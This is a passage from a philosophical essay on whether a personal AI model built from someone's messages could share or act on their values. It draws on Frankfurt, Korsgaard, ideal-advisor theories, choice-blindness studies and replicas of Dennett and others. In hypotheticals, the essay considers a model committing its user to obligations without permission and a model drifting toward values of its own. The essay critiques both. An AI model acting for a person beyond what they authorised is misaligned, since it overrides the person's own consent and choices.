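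Watson replies that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If Ana feels drawn to the office but wishes to go home, a further wish about which should win only adds another desire to the conflict, and she might not care about that one either. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection, and thought that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson finds this arbitrary unless something other than the desire's order explains why it represents the person's own position.

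Watson's own explanation relies on the difference between valuing and desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet even though he sees nothing good in doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as those of a good and defensible life. He specifies a cool moment because desires can temporarily colour judgment. The report on Ana's screen may seem urgent at eight in the evening, but the next morning she may see that it could have waited. Watson also thinks that people deciding what to do usually think about their options rather than their own desires. Ana would ask whether the promotion is worth having, not which of her desires she wants to act on.

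Christine Korsgaard, drawing on Kant, treats endorsement as a test that people apply to each impulse. Because we can notice an impulse, we can step back and ask whether it is a reason to act. It is a reason if we could make acting on it a law for ourselves, which depends on our "practical identity", the descriptions under which we value ourselves. Ana values herself as an engineer and a daughter. She might accept missing her father's call because the bridge design has an error in it, but not because everyone else is still at work.

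One of Korsgaard's examples shows why it isn't enough to approve of a trait in general. A lawyer finds a dead client's latest will, which moves his fortune from medical research to a worthless nephew. She disapproves of injustice only because unjust acts usually do harm, and she believes that secretly destroying this will would do good. Her general approval of justice therefore gives her no reason to be just here. Korsgaard concludes that a person has to reflect on the particular motive. Even if Ana approves a profile that describes her as loyal and hard-working, her builder still doesn't know whether she would endorse staying late this Thursday.

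### Where they disagree about Ana

All three accounts agree that Ana, as described so far, doesn't endorse her late evenings. They disagree if we change the details.

| Suppose that Ana … | Frankfurt | Watson | Korsgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| has never thought about her late evenings | Neither staying nor leaving is more truly her own | Her values may already count against staying, if that follows from ends she would defend | By staying, she treats the pull of the office as a reason |
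| visits her father out of a guilt she learned as a child, and wants it to go on moving her | The guilt is a motive of her own | The visits express a value only if she judges them worthwhile | The guilt gives her a reason only if she can endorse acting on it, for example as his daughter |
| wants ambition to drive her, but calmly judges that it is spoiling her life | The ambition is her own | She does not value what it drives her to do | She still has to settle whether it is a reason |

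Watson describes a case much like Ana's guilty visits, in which someone feels bad at the thought of moving away from their family, but only because of their upbringing, and doesn't judge that they ought to stay. Ana's sense of failure when she misses a visit is therefore weaker evidence that she values the visits than it looks. To find out, the builder would have to ask whether she would defend them. Ambition is a harder case for Watson, who later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace what they don't judge to be best.

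Manipulation is a problem for both Watson and Frankfurt. In his introduction to the collection, Watson asks whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have exactly the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires, and he admits in a footnote that the difficulty applies to his own paper too. If Ana's firm had spent years teaching her to be proud of exhaustion, she might endorse her late evenings without hesitation. An assistant that talked to her every day could have a similar influence.

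Without deciding which philosopher is right, a builder can ask Ana whether she wants this motive to move her, whether she would defend it on a calm Saturday, and whether she thinks it is a good enough reason to stay this Thursday. If she answers yes to all three, she endorses the motive on any of the accounts.

### Evidence, ownership and permission

Suppose the model infers that Ana puts her father ahead of her career, and she reads this and agrees. Her agreement could serve three different purposes.

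Ana's endorsement could be evidence that the model is right. Her sister's agreement would be evidence too, though probably weaker. Such evidence can mislead. For example, Ana may agree because the description flatters her.

Endorsement could also contribute to **ownership**, as part of what makes a value the person's own. Frankfurt thinks of identification this way. On his view, a reluctant addict who has both a craving and a wish to resist it makes the wish more truly his own by siding with it. Others think endorsement is more like recognition. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses James Griffin's claim that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. If Griffin is right, Ana's endorsement doesn't make time with her father worth wanting, but it may show that she has noticed it is worth wanting.

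Finally, Ana's endorsement could give the model **permission** to act for her, for example by declining the promotion in her name. She could agree with every word of the description and still forbid the model to write to her manager, or she could let it decline for her while thinking that it has misunderstood her reasons. The builder could not tell from a button marked "Yes, that's me" which of these she meant.

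### Whether a perfect prediction leaves anything out

Now suppose a model could predict without error what Ana would endorse. This would fully replace her endorsement as evidence, because someone who knew that the model was never wrong would learn nothing more by asking her. (To know that it was never wrong, of course, someone would first have had to ask her a great many questions.)

Predicting that Ana would endorse a value does not make the value hers. If a value is Ana's because she *would* endorse it, we can learn from an accurate prediction that the value is hers, but a fact about Ana makes it hers. If she has to actually endorse it, the prediction describes something that hasn't happened yet, as when a friend foresees a commitment before she makes it. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks Korsgaard why a reflective person has to grant or withhold endorsement at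 all, instead of passively observing what they believe and do. A predictor can observe Ana in this way, but she can't just observe herself, at least while she is making up her mind. If she read a prediction that she would endorse the promotion, she would still have to decide whether to take it, and the prediction would be a poor reason to do so.

Nor does a prediction give permission. An estate agent who knows that you would sell your flat for $300,000 hasn't bought it.

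A serious objection to this is that asking Ana looks like a formality if the predictions are perfect. The model would accept an offer only when she would have accepted it, so her will determines the outcome just as it would if someone had asked her. We may resent people who decide things for us only because they often guess wrong.

That probably explains much of the resentment, and for some decisions the objection succeeds. If the model orders the lunch that Ana would have ordered, it is hard to see what she has lost. But if Ana has hurt a friend and her model sends him exactly the apology she would have written, he can fairly say, when he finds out, that she hasn't apologised. The point of an apology is that the person who did the wrong makes it, and promises and consent work the same way. If the model accepts the promotion overnight, Ana wakes up with obligations she never took on, even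 though she would have if asked.

Prediction can still save Ana a lot of work. She might authorise the model to decline any meeting it predicts she would decline, and then never look at the individual replies. The model's predictions would determine which meetings it declines, but it would have permission to decline them because Ana actually endorsed the arrangement.

### What a better-informed Ana would endorse

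Ana's actual judgment may rest on a mistake. She might turn down the promotion because she wrongly believes it involves travel. To account for such mistakes, ideal-advisor theories define a person's good as what a better-informed version of that person would want for them. These theories are attractive because they connect a person's good with what can motivate that person, while discounting desires based on ignorance.

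Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed person would want his *actual* self to want, because the two are in different situations.

Michael Smith makes a similar point with Watson's squash player. If the player were fully rational, he would walk across the court and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player is so angry that he would probably hit the man if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave. The ideal self is therefore an adviser, not an example to copy. A calm and confident Ana would discuss the promotion with her manager in the corridor and bargain for her Sundays. But the actual Ana finds it hard to refuse him in person, so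 her calmer self would advise her to ask for a week to decide and reply by email.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies this idea to the question of what a very powerful AI should do for humanity. He proposes that it should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. His simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition favours box B. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. A model of one person can ignore that part, but it still faces three problems that he identifies:

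- **Spread.** The extrapolation might come out in many different ways.
- **Muddle.** The person's wishes might contradict one another.
- **Distance.** It might be hard to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Fred's case involves hardly any distance, because you could open the box, but predicting that Ana would no longer care about her father after a thousand years of thought involves a great deal.

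### Objections to ideal advisors

Connie Rosati doubts that the advisor has any authority over the person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who had learned everything, including what it is like to live every possible life, might care about very different things. If the fully informed Ana found an old man's company on a Sunday too trivial to consider, the actual Ana could reasonably ask why she should listen.

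Rosati also argues that these theories identify a person with their present motives, although someone may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Ana's ideal might be to become less competitive, but an advisor who only added information to her present motives could help her outrank her classmate more efficiently. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives, so the theory can include them. This reply works if Ana's ideal already moves her to some extent, but it leaves open how much weight the advisor should give the ideal when it conflicts with the rivalry.

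David Sobel questions whether one mind could hold all the relevant information. To compare two lives fairly, the advisor apparently needs to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives are possible only for people who don't know the alternatives. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is never having seriously considered anything else. The advisor might try to experience each life with her memory of the others suppressed, and then remember them all at once. Sobel doubts that her verdict would be reliable, because she might be overwhelmed, or be most impressed by whichever life contrasted most sharply with the rest.

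David Velleman points out that the same facts can be presented in different ways, and that the presentation affects what people want. Suppose Ana's father probably has ten years to live. At six visits a year, she will see him about sixty more times. It is also true that the promotion would take up one of her free evenings each week. Ana might make up her mind on hearing the number sixty, but be unmoved on hearing about the free evening. Telling her all the facts doesn't solve this problem, because they still have to be presented in some way.

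These objections are strongest against theories that require complete information. Lonnie needs only one fact, and Ana may need only a few about the job. A defender can also count only advice that stays the same under several accurate presentations, but must then admit that sometimes there is none. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* replies to five objections, including the objection that nobody can feasibly reconstruct informed preferences, and concludes that economists are justified in relying on specific versions of the theory.

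*On the limits of idealized values* lists several kinds of improvement to choose from, including full information, vivid imagination, the removal of biases, and negotiation between representatives of different perspectives. These may lead to different verdicts about the same person. Ana could choose the procedure herself, and Yudkowsky similarly proposes that people's wishes should govern how the extrapolation is done. But then the result depends on what the actual Ana endorses, which the ideal advisor was supposed to improve on.

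### Whether a personal model could be the advisor

The case for relying on prediction is strongest if an ideal-advisor theory is true. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's argument, distinguishes responses that track an independent truth about what we have reason to do from responses that constitute the truth about it. Ideal-advisor theorists typically mean the second kind. For them, the informed Ana's approval makes something good for the actual Ana, so anyone with a model that could predict what the informed Ana would say could learn what is good for the actual Ana without asking her.

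But the model's answer would still only be evidence of what the informed Ana would say, and it would be very difficult to check. A builder can test a prediction about Ana's survey answers by giving her the survey, but can't test this one the same way because the informed Ana doesn't exist. The models in the survey studies often failed to capture what sets one person apart even on ordinary questions, which gives little reason for confidence here. If a model predicted what a thoughtful person in general would want, rather than what Ana would, its advice might still sound very wise, so the error could be hard to notice.

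As a more modest kind of advisor, the model could correct Ana's belief about travel, show her the sixty visits and the free evening side by side, and ask what she thinks now, instead of telling her what she would conclude. This keeps what Yudkowsky calls the "distance" short, because Ana can follow each step, check it and reject it.

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose iSAGE, a hypothetical language model trained on material the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts and conversations about moral dilemmas, and perhaps on records of behaviour. It would show users what a person who had made their past choices seems to prioritise and which option that person would probably take, with its reasons and degree of confidence. Users could accept or reject the result, and would learn something about themselves even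 by rejecting it, Giubilini and colleagues argue. The researchers add that people remember their past choices in self-serving ways, which a written record could correct.

Their example, Alex, resembles Ana. Alex cares about her family and calls her parents every week, but a new job brings long hours and frequent travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE detects growing gaps between visits and suggests scheduling video calls before her trips. This suggestion would be useful whatever Alex values most. But iSAGE also reports that family and loyalty have become less dominant values for her over the past year, compared with career and success. That conclusion relies on a normative assumption that Alex might not share, since her calendar would look the same if she valued her family as much as ever but had a manager she couldn't refuse.

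Giubilini and colleagues describe their proposal as purely theoretical and discuss several objections to it. Users might come to doubt their own ability to judge themselves. A committed environmentalist might give up altogether when she learns how far she falls short of her ideals. Giubilini and colleagues also apply critics' worries about self-tracking to iSAGE: that people neglect whatever a system can't measure, start to treat moral growth as a game, and blame themselves for problems with social causes. For example, Alex's employer might be the one who ought to change.

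An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that such a model could direct its user's development and so make its predictions come true. If Alex believes a prediction that career now matters more to her than family, she may start to live accordingly. Being able to reject the prediction protects her only if she can tell when it is wrong.

### Defending the opposite of what one said

A Swedish experiment suggests that people can be bad at this. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 participants, the statements were general principles. For the other 79, they were about issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism.

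A strip of paper lightly glued to the first page carried some of the statements and covered others with the opposite meaning. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the strip stuck there and came off, leaving their ratings beside the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain three of the answers, two of them reversed.

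Participants corrected only 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues at the time. Even when people who said afterwards that something had felt wrong are counted as having noticed, 69% accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Participants did have opinions on these matters. The researchers excluded neutral ratings, and the accepted reversals moved participants' positions by an average of 4.4 points on the scale. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the strongest answers, they missed 31% of the reversals.

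Most of them also argued for the answers they had not given. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and judged which side each speaker was on. On at least one statement, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that all three raters agreed. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing that their answers had been reversed. Politically active participants caught more reversals in statements about current issues than in statements of general principle.

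Psychologists call this choice blindness and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts the experiment. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and in three of 15 trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice by citing features that only the face they had rejected had.

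Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may show a flexibility that is sometimes reasonable on complicated questions. They are reluctant to conclude that the participants in the park had no real moral opinions, or that such surveys measure nothing. People partly construct their preferences when someone asks, and the participants had good reason to trust a form they had just filled in themselves. Correcting the form would have been easy for them, since most people have at some point ticked the wrong box or misread a question.

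The results don't transfer directly to personal models, because Ana would know that the answers came from a machine, which might make her more suspicious. But a good model would write in her style and could cite her messages, which would give her some of the same reasons to think "I suppose I did say that". If she read that she puts her career first because she values independence, she might find the explanation convincing and even add to it. Her approval would then be weak evidence that the model was right, and so would her reasons, since the people in the park had reasons too.

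### Better ways to check a model

The simplest improvement is for Ana to answer before she sees the model's answer. Her builder can then compare the two answers without relying on her to notice a difference. He should ask her the questions over several sittings and in different words, because a single answer may depend on her mood or the phrasing.

Ana can't answer every question in advance, so for the rest the builder has to rely on her approval of the model's answers. He can test how reliable her approval is with **reversed decoys**, which are answers that say the opposite of what she said earlier. He mixes these into the model's real answers, along with some that repeat what she said, and counts how many reversals and how many repeats she approves.

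Suppose she approves 81% of the model's real answers, 95% of the answers that repeat her own, and 60% of the reversed ones. Let *r* be the share of the model's real answers that are right. If she approves right answers as often as repeated ones, and wrong answers as often as reversed ones, then 0.81 = 0.95*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*). This gives *r* = (0.81 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.60, so only 60% of the model's answers would be right.

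| Reversed answers that Ana approves | Share of the model's answers that are right, if she approves 81% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 44% |

The real figure could be even lower, because a model's mistakes are usually harder to spot than a complete reversal. The builder could include some decoys that change only a reason or a degree, for example by having Ana visit her father out of duty when she has said she enjoys his company.

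**Delayed retesting** shows whether the model has changed Ana's mind. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that when people are given an option they rejected as though they had chosen it, they can come to prefer it within seconds, so asking Ana again straight away might only measure the model's influence. Instead, the builder could randomly divide questions she has already answered into three groups. He would show her the model's answers to the first group and reversed answers to the second, show her nothing for the third, and ask her all the questions again a month later.

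Her answers to the third group would show how much her opinions change anyway. If her other answers moved towards whatever she was shown, genuine or reversed, she was probably following the suggestion. If they moved only towards the model's genuine answers, it would be more plausible that she had learned something true about herself from the model. But the genuine answers might simply have been better argued, so the builder would have to make the reversed ones equally persuasive.

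This test would leave Ana with false beliefs about herself for a month. Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick at the end of each session, and suspect that some of the reversed opinions might otherwise have lasted. Ana could agree beforehand to receive some false answers, but she would then read the answers more carefully than usual, and the test would overestimate how many mistakes she normally catches. The builder could also limit the delayed decoys to minor matters and avoid her father and the promotion, but those are the subjects on which he most needs to know whether he can trust her approval.

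## Whether the model would be an agent with the person's values

Suppose Ana's model passes every check its builder can devise. It matches the answers she gave beforehand, and she reliably rejects the decoys while approving its real answers. It might still be only a very good description of her. Premise 3 of the argument for reconstruction is the stronger claim that a model can have the same dispositions as the person. Ana is disposed to notice that her father sounds tired on the phone, to lose the thread of a meeting because of it, and to ring him back afterwards. A model could answer every question about her correctly without ever doing anything like this.

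### Predicting, playing and valuing

Ana's sister can predict that Ana will turn down a weekend away. If Ana goes, her sister has made a wrong prediction but hasn't let their father down.

An actress playing Ana would speak and react as Ana does. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes a real case of this. Laokoon, a group of Berlin artists, obtained five years of an anonymous woman's Google searches and made a film in which an actress re-enacted her life. When the woman met the actress, she found the reconstruction strikingly accurate, even about how she had felt at various times. She ended the meeting when she could no longer separate her own memories from the fiction. Yet nobody would conclude that the actress had acquired the woman's concerns, since she could stop acting on them when filming ended.

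Ana can't set her values aside. Her commitment to her father affects what she notices and plans even when nobody has mentioned him. If a model wrote "Sorry, Sundays are for Dad", it could be predicting what Ana would write, playing her as a character, or refusing on its own behalf, and we couldn't tell which from the words alone.

### What an agent needs

Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people are planning agents. An intention settles what a person will do, while a desire is only one consideration among many. If Ana intends to spend Christmas with her father, she stops asking herself each morning whether to go. She has to work out how to get there, and she can't also agree to inspect a bridge that day. She may reconsider if the trains stop running, but not simply because her mood has changed.

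Bratman calls general intentions policies. Ana's intention to keep Sundays free for her father when work allows is one. In later papers, Bratman adds policies about what to treat as a reason. Ana could have a policy of giving her rivalry no weight when she chooses a job. On his view, this policy would represent her standpoint in a way that a passing wish could not, because it organises her thinking over years. This is one answer to Watson's objection that a desire about a desire is just another desire.

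An agent also has to respond to reasons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza propose a condition of moral responsibility based on what the process that produces an action would do in different circumstances. The process must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and a good enough reason must be able to make it act differently. This condition is also a good test of valuing. Suppose Ana's father remarries and asks her to ring before she comes. She will ring if she cares about him, but a program with a rule to book a train every other month will keep booking trains without ringing first.

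Some philosophers add that an agent must have something at stake. John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers don't give a damn. On a demanding version, only a living thing that has to keep itself alive can care about anything. That seems too strict, because people care about many things that don't affect their survival, such as what happens after they die. A weak version requires only that an agent pursue aims that can fail and adjust when they do. But a chess program does that, so caring must involve something more, and there is no agreed test for distinguishing it from merely pursuing aims.

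| Criterion | Model that only answers questions | Model that runs continuously and acts |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and policies | Can state a plan, but does nothing to carry it out | Can keep a plan, find the means and refuse what clashes with it, if its memory works |
| Response to reasons | Its answers can change when someone mentions a reason | Its actions can change too, and it can look for reasons itself |
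| Something at stake | It has no project that could fail | Its projects can fail, but whether that matters to it is disputed |

A model that only answers questions can write "I'll be there at Christmas", but it can't act on that sentence when 24 December comes. If the builder gives the model Ana's calendar, a store of its past conversations and the ability to act when nobody is talking to it, it can book the train, turn down the bridge inspection, and find a bus if the train doesn't run. A model that did this would be doing much of what Bratman describes.

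The model's policy might be only a line of text that it rereads each time it starts. People rely on diaries too, so this doesn't rule out that the model holds the policy. The builder could test this by deleting the line about Sundays. Ana would still be committed to her father if she lost her diary, because the commitment is tied to her memories, her guilt and her other plans. If the model starts filling Sundays with meetings, it was only following a note. It would be better evidence that the model holds the policy if it worked out from its other plans that something was missing and restored the line.

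### The functionalist case

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it is made of. On this view, Ana values her father's company because something in her responds to news of him, directs her attention, combines with her beliefs to produce plans, and makes her feel bad when the plans fail. A machine would value his company too if it had a state with the same causes and effects.

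A model needs more than the right answers to be an agent with the person's values. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine called Blockhead. A team works out in advance the best answer to anything a judge might ask, and the machine looks the answers up. It could give all of Ana's answers, but nothing in it would connect her father's fall with her interest in a job near him, because each answer would be a separate entry. Language models are not lookup tables like this, but the example shows why functionalists care about how a system produces its answers.

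In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) defends a functionalist view of consciousness. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with computing elements that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness were lost, it would either vanish with the replacement of one tiny part or fade gradually, leaving the person badly wrong about their own experience while insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that a machine with the same organisation would be conscious. Some properties carry over to a simulation and others don't, since a simulated computer is a computer but a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

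Values seem more like the computer. If they consist of dispositions, as premise 1 says, the machine at the end of this process would have Ana's values because it would have all her dispositions. Anyone who thinks caring requires feeling would also need Chalmers's argument about consciousness to reach this conclusion. We don't have to decide whether the machine would *be* Ana, because a copy could share her values without being her. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of him would have all his qualities and still be someone else.

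He also discusses reconstructing a person from records, including brain scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's testimony. He thinks a superintelligent AI might reconstruct much of a person even from limited records, because human minds are built in only certain ways. He doesn't settle whether a reconstructed Einstein would be Einstein himself, as if waking from a long coma, or only a copy of him.

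Chalmers's superintelligence would use Ana's messages to infer how her mind is organised and then rebuild that organisation, whereas a personal language model uses them to predict what she would write next. The best way to predict her perfectly might be to model whatever in her produces the messages. But the weak individuation in most of the survey studies suggests that current models rely on much simpler patterns, such as what engineers of her age usually say. Chalmers's argument therefore supports premise 3 much more strongly for a copy of Ana's organisation than for a language model built from her records.

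### The case that a model only plays a part

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest describing a chatbot as an underlying model playing a character, which it could exchange for another. After an hour as Ana, the model could play the classmate she wants to outrank, and argue just as fluently that Ana is wasting her talent on her father. Ana could play the classmate at a party too, but she would still have her own values afterwards.

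The lapses of existing replicas fit this view. *Sideloading* distinguishes the modelled personality from the AI that runs it, which may know much more than the person. When Turchin asked his own model complex questions, it sometimes dropped his personality and behaved like an AI assistant. The model was also more aggressive and vulgar than he is, which he thinks was probably due to stereotypes about his age and nationality.

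*Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (Häyry, 2025) describes an interview with an AI version of the philosopher Peter Singer. Häyry, who knows Singer, found the answers close to what he would expect, except that the AI tended to avoid confrontation at some crucial points. Singer had the same impression. This may be because chatbot makers usually train their models to be agreeable. If so, the replica had Singer's conclusions but not his willingness to press them on people who dislike them.

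A defender of premise 3 can reply that the values belong to the character, not to the model underneath. After all, nobody says that Ana's neurons love her father. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) makes a similar point about language. Google searches found no earlier source for many of the more striking phrases a language model produced, so it is unclear whose words they are if not the model's own. But a novelist's characters also say things that nobody has said before, and they have no commitments outside the book.

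Continuity would help the defender more than originality does. If a man pretends to be patient with his children for thirty years, even when he is exhausted and nobody else is there, he has become patient. Similarly, if a system played only Ana, remembered the commitments it had made as her, and kept acting on her values when its general training pushed the other way, it would be hard to say what was missing.

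The builder could test for this by having an important client ask the model, politely and repeatedly, to give up one of Ana's Sundays with her father. A model trained to be helpful will probably give in. But Ana sometimes gives in too, as she did in the corridor, so refusing every time would also be wrong. If the model holds her values, it should make up for the lost Sunday afterwards without anyone telling it to, for example by moving the visit.

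### Slivers of a person

Karpus and Strasser start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, meaning the memories, beliefs, desires and other features that carry over from one time to another. Since a person can have many or few of these connections, Karpus and Strasser treat personhood as a matter of degree and avoid the all-or-nothing question of whether a replica is the person.

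Karpus and Strasser think a replica that carried everything in someone's psychology would extend that person almost completely, but they consider such a replica as far-fetched as teleportation. They think an advanced chatbot could be a "zombie replica", which uses information about a person's likes, beliefs and outlook to do what the person would have done, but experiences nothing. They leave open whether connectedness requires consciousness. If it does, a zombie replica doesn't extend the person at all. Otherwise, it may carry a "sliver" of them, which is too little for the person to continue. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* similarly asks whether such models could offer a kind of "person extension" that doesn't depend on biological continuity.

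A replica that carries no part of a person could still pass something on to other people, as a book does when a reader takes up its author's outlook. Karpus and Strasser ask whether it is absurd to think that part of Parfit lives on in his readers. One could avoid that conclusion by saying that only something with autonomy, the ability to form its own beliefs, desires and intentions, can be a person or extend one. They also note that a chatbot differs from a book in an important way, because it chooses the words itself instead of always presenting the author's, and so does some of the interpreting.

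Karpus and Strasser add that for one person's desires to carry over to another, the second person must adopt them sincerely. Causal influence isn't enough, since a reader may dislike a book so much that she comes to believe the opposite of what it says. They have people in mind, but one can apply the same condition to a replica. Ana's messages certainly cause her model's answers. But a prosecutor's speech may also draw on every page of a defendant's diary without the prosecutor adopting any of the defendant's values. So the causal link doesn't settle whether the model holds Ana's values.

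Measuring connectedness on a single scale can also hide whether the model has the person's values. A model might have thousands of Ana's memories and none of her commitments, like a patient with frontotemporal dementia whose memory is intact.

### The Dennett experiment

Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel built a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett by fine-tuning GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles, then tested how closely it resembled him. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* (2022), they write that their technical aim was to find the best way to build such a model and their philosophical aim was to explore its limits and risks. Strasser says in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that one attraction of using a living philosopher was that they could ask him what he thought of the results.

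Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) report the experiment in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Participants had to find Dennett's answer among the five. Someone guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers expected experts on his work to reach 80%. The 25 experts were right 51% of the time, and 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Another 98 people with no special background were close to chance at telling the model's answers from a human philosopher's.

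The result is impressive for GPT-3, which is now several generations old, but it concerns short written answers on subjects that Dennett had written about for decades. The model had no plans and only answered questions.

In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel writes that the model arguably expressed Dennett's views on one question more faithfully than Dennett did. That is possible if "Dennett's views" means the ones in his books. But a living philosopher can depart from his books because he has changed his mind or thought of something new, and then the answer that matches the books is out of date. Dennett had agreed to the project on the condition that no third party would get access to the model and that it would not outlive him. Karpus and Strasser report that his collaborators deleted it after he died.

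### Turchin's model of himself

Alexey Turchin built a model of himself in 2024 by writing a very long prompt about his life and correcting it repeatedly. After about a month's work he rated it on four measures:

- **Facts, 70%.** This is how accurately it answers questions about his life, such as what he did in a given year.
- **Vibe, 20%.** This is how well it captures his style and personality, in his own judgment and that of people who know him.
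- **Brilliant insights, near zero.** He asked it for interesting tweets, and most were banal.
- **Coarseness, 10%.** He had written down about 1,000 pages of memories, and estimates that a fairly complete record would take about 10,000.

These scores are one man's rough estimates about himself, and newer models can handle far longer prompts. Turchin admits that the score for facts is higher because he knew which general questions to expect and had already written down the answers. None of the four measures tests whether the model cares about anything he cares about, but the low score for insights suggests that it had trouble going beyond its records, which it would need to do to apply his values to something new.

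The model mostly responded only when asked a question. Turchin could ask it to continue his actions on its own, but it tended to produce either science fiction or a detailed account of a typical day. He didn't normally tell it that it was a model, and thinks telling it would make it "a different entity". He gives sideloading one of the lowest scores of any route to immortality on whether the result "will be me". Even so, he thinks a model that isn't him could carry out things he cares about, especially altruistic goals. These two views are consistent, because a colleague can also finish a person's work without being that person.

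### The model of Igor Kiriluk

The model of Igor Kiriluk, the Moscow community organiser who died in 2022, comes closer to an agent. Its makers had about 2,000 pages of his private messages, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and his mother's memories. They chose to build a system with goals rather than a passive chatbot. It keeps a record of all its conversations and restarts itself every half hour to plan what to do next. They also gave it an imaginary garden to live in and, at his mother's request, a cat.

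One close friend said the model conveyed Kiriluk's style, slang and interests very accurately, but other people reacted badly to it. Its makers say it often forgets things, keeps returning to his unfinished doctoral thesis, and needs somebody to correct its errors by hand every day. They have no record of his inner life because he never kept a diary.

Kiriluk was working on his thesis when he died, and someone who valued the work would return to it. But on Bratman's account, intending to finish a thesis involves taking steps and noticing progress, and a model that goes in circles shows neither. An early fault raises similar doubts about whether the model responds to reasons. When someone told it that an article had come out months before, it agreed, but in later conversations it still said that it ought to finish the article. The fix was a separate file of current facts that the system reads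 first every time.

Other components create the appearance of an inner life more directly. One selects bodily complaints at random, with a minimum number of messages before the same complaint can recur. Another, labelled "free will", randomly selects whether to answer normally, answer reluctantly or change the subject. This isn't a decision, despite the label, although a better system could in principle give the component real reasons to work with. An AI wrote the technical description of the system, and no independent test accompanies it, so the friend's remarks about how the model sounds and what it talks about are the best available evidence that it resembles Kiriluk. People also correct the model every day, so it is hard to know how much of his character it would keep if they stopped.

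### Divergence after copying

A model that remembers its conversations soon has a history of its own. Chalmers imagines copying a man called Dave into a computer without destroying his brain. Within a short time, the original (BioDave) and the copy (DigiDave) may have quite different mental states because they have had different experiences. Kiriluk's model has already had a conversation that Kiriluk never had, with a model of Leo Tolstoy.

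Suppose Ana's model runs for a year, managing her diary and ringing her father every day with his agreement. Its priorities could change in several ways:

- It learns that he is happiest on the days when a neighbour comes to play chess, and gives less weight to Ana's visits and more to the neighbour's. Ana might well do the same if she knew. Her underlying value, his happiness, hasn't changed.
- Colleagues thank it whenever it accepts a meeting, and it gradually accepts more of them. Ana would regard this as corruption, much like her own habit of staying late.
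- It grows attached to a charity that it deals with on her behalf, and starts putting the charity's requests ahead of hers. There may be nothing wrong with the charity, but this is the model's value and not Ana's.

These changes may not be Ana's, even if a model with exactly her dispositions would also have her dispositions to change, and so would change just as she would have in its place. Ana will never hold four hundred conversations in a day or discover that she is a program. Two sisters brought up with the same values may also come to disagree, each for reasons that make sense given her upbringing and experience. We would say that each has her own values, even if we could trace them all back to their mother.

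It is difficult to make a model that is both an agent and faithful to Ana. If the model can respond to reasons, it can encounter ones that Ana never did and change its values in response. Freezing the model prevents this, but removes much of what made it an agent. A frozen model also won't stay faithful to Ana, because she keeps changing. Turchin's model, for example, continued to treat 9 March 2024 as the current date.

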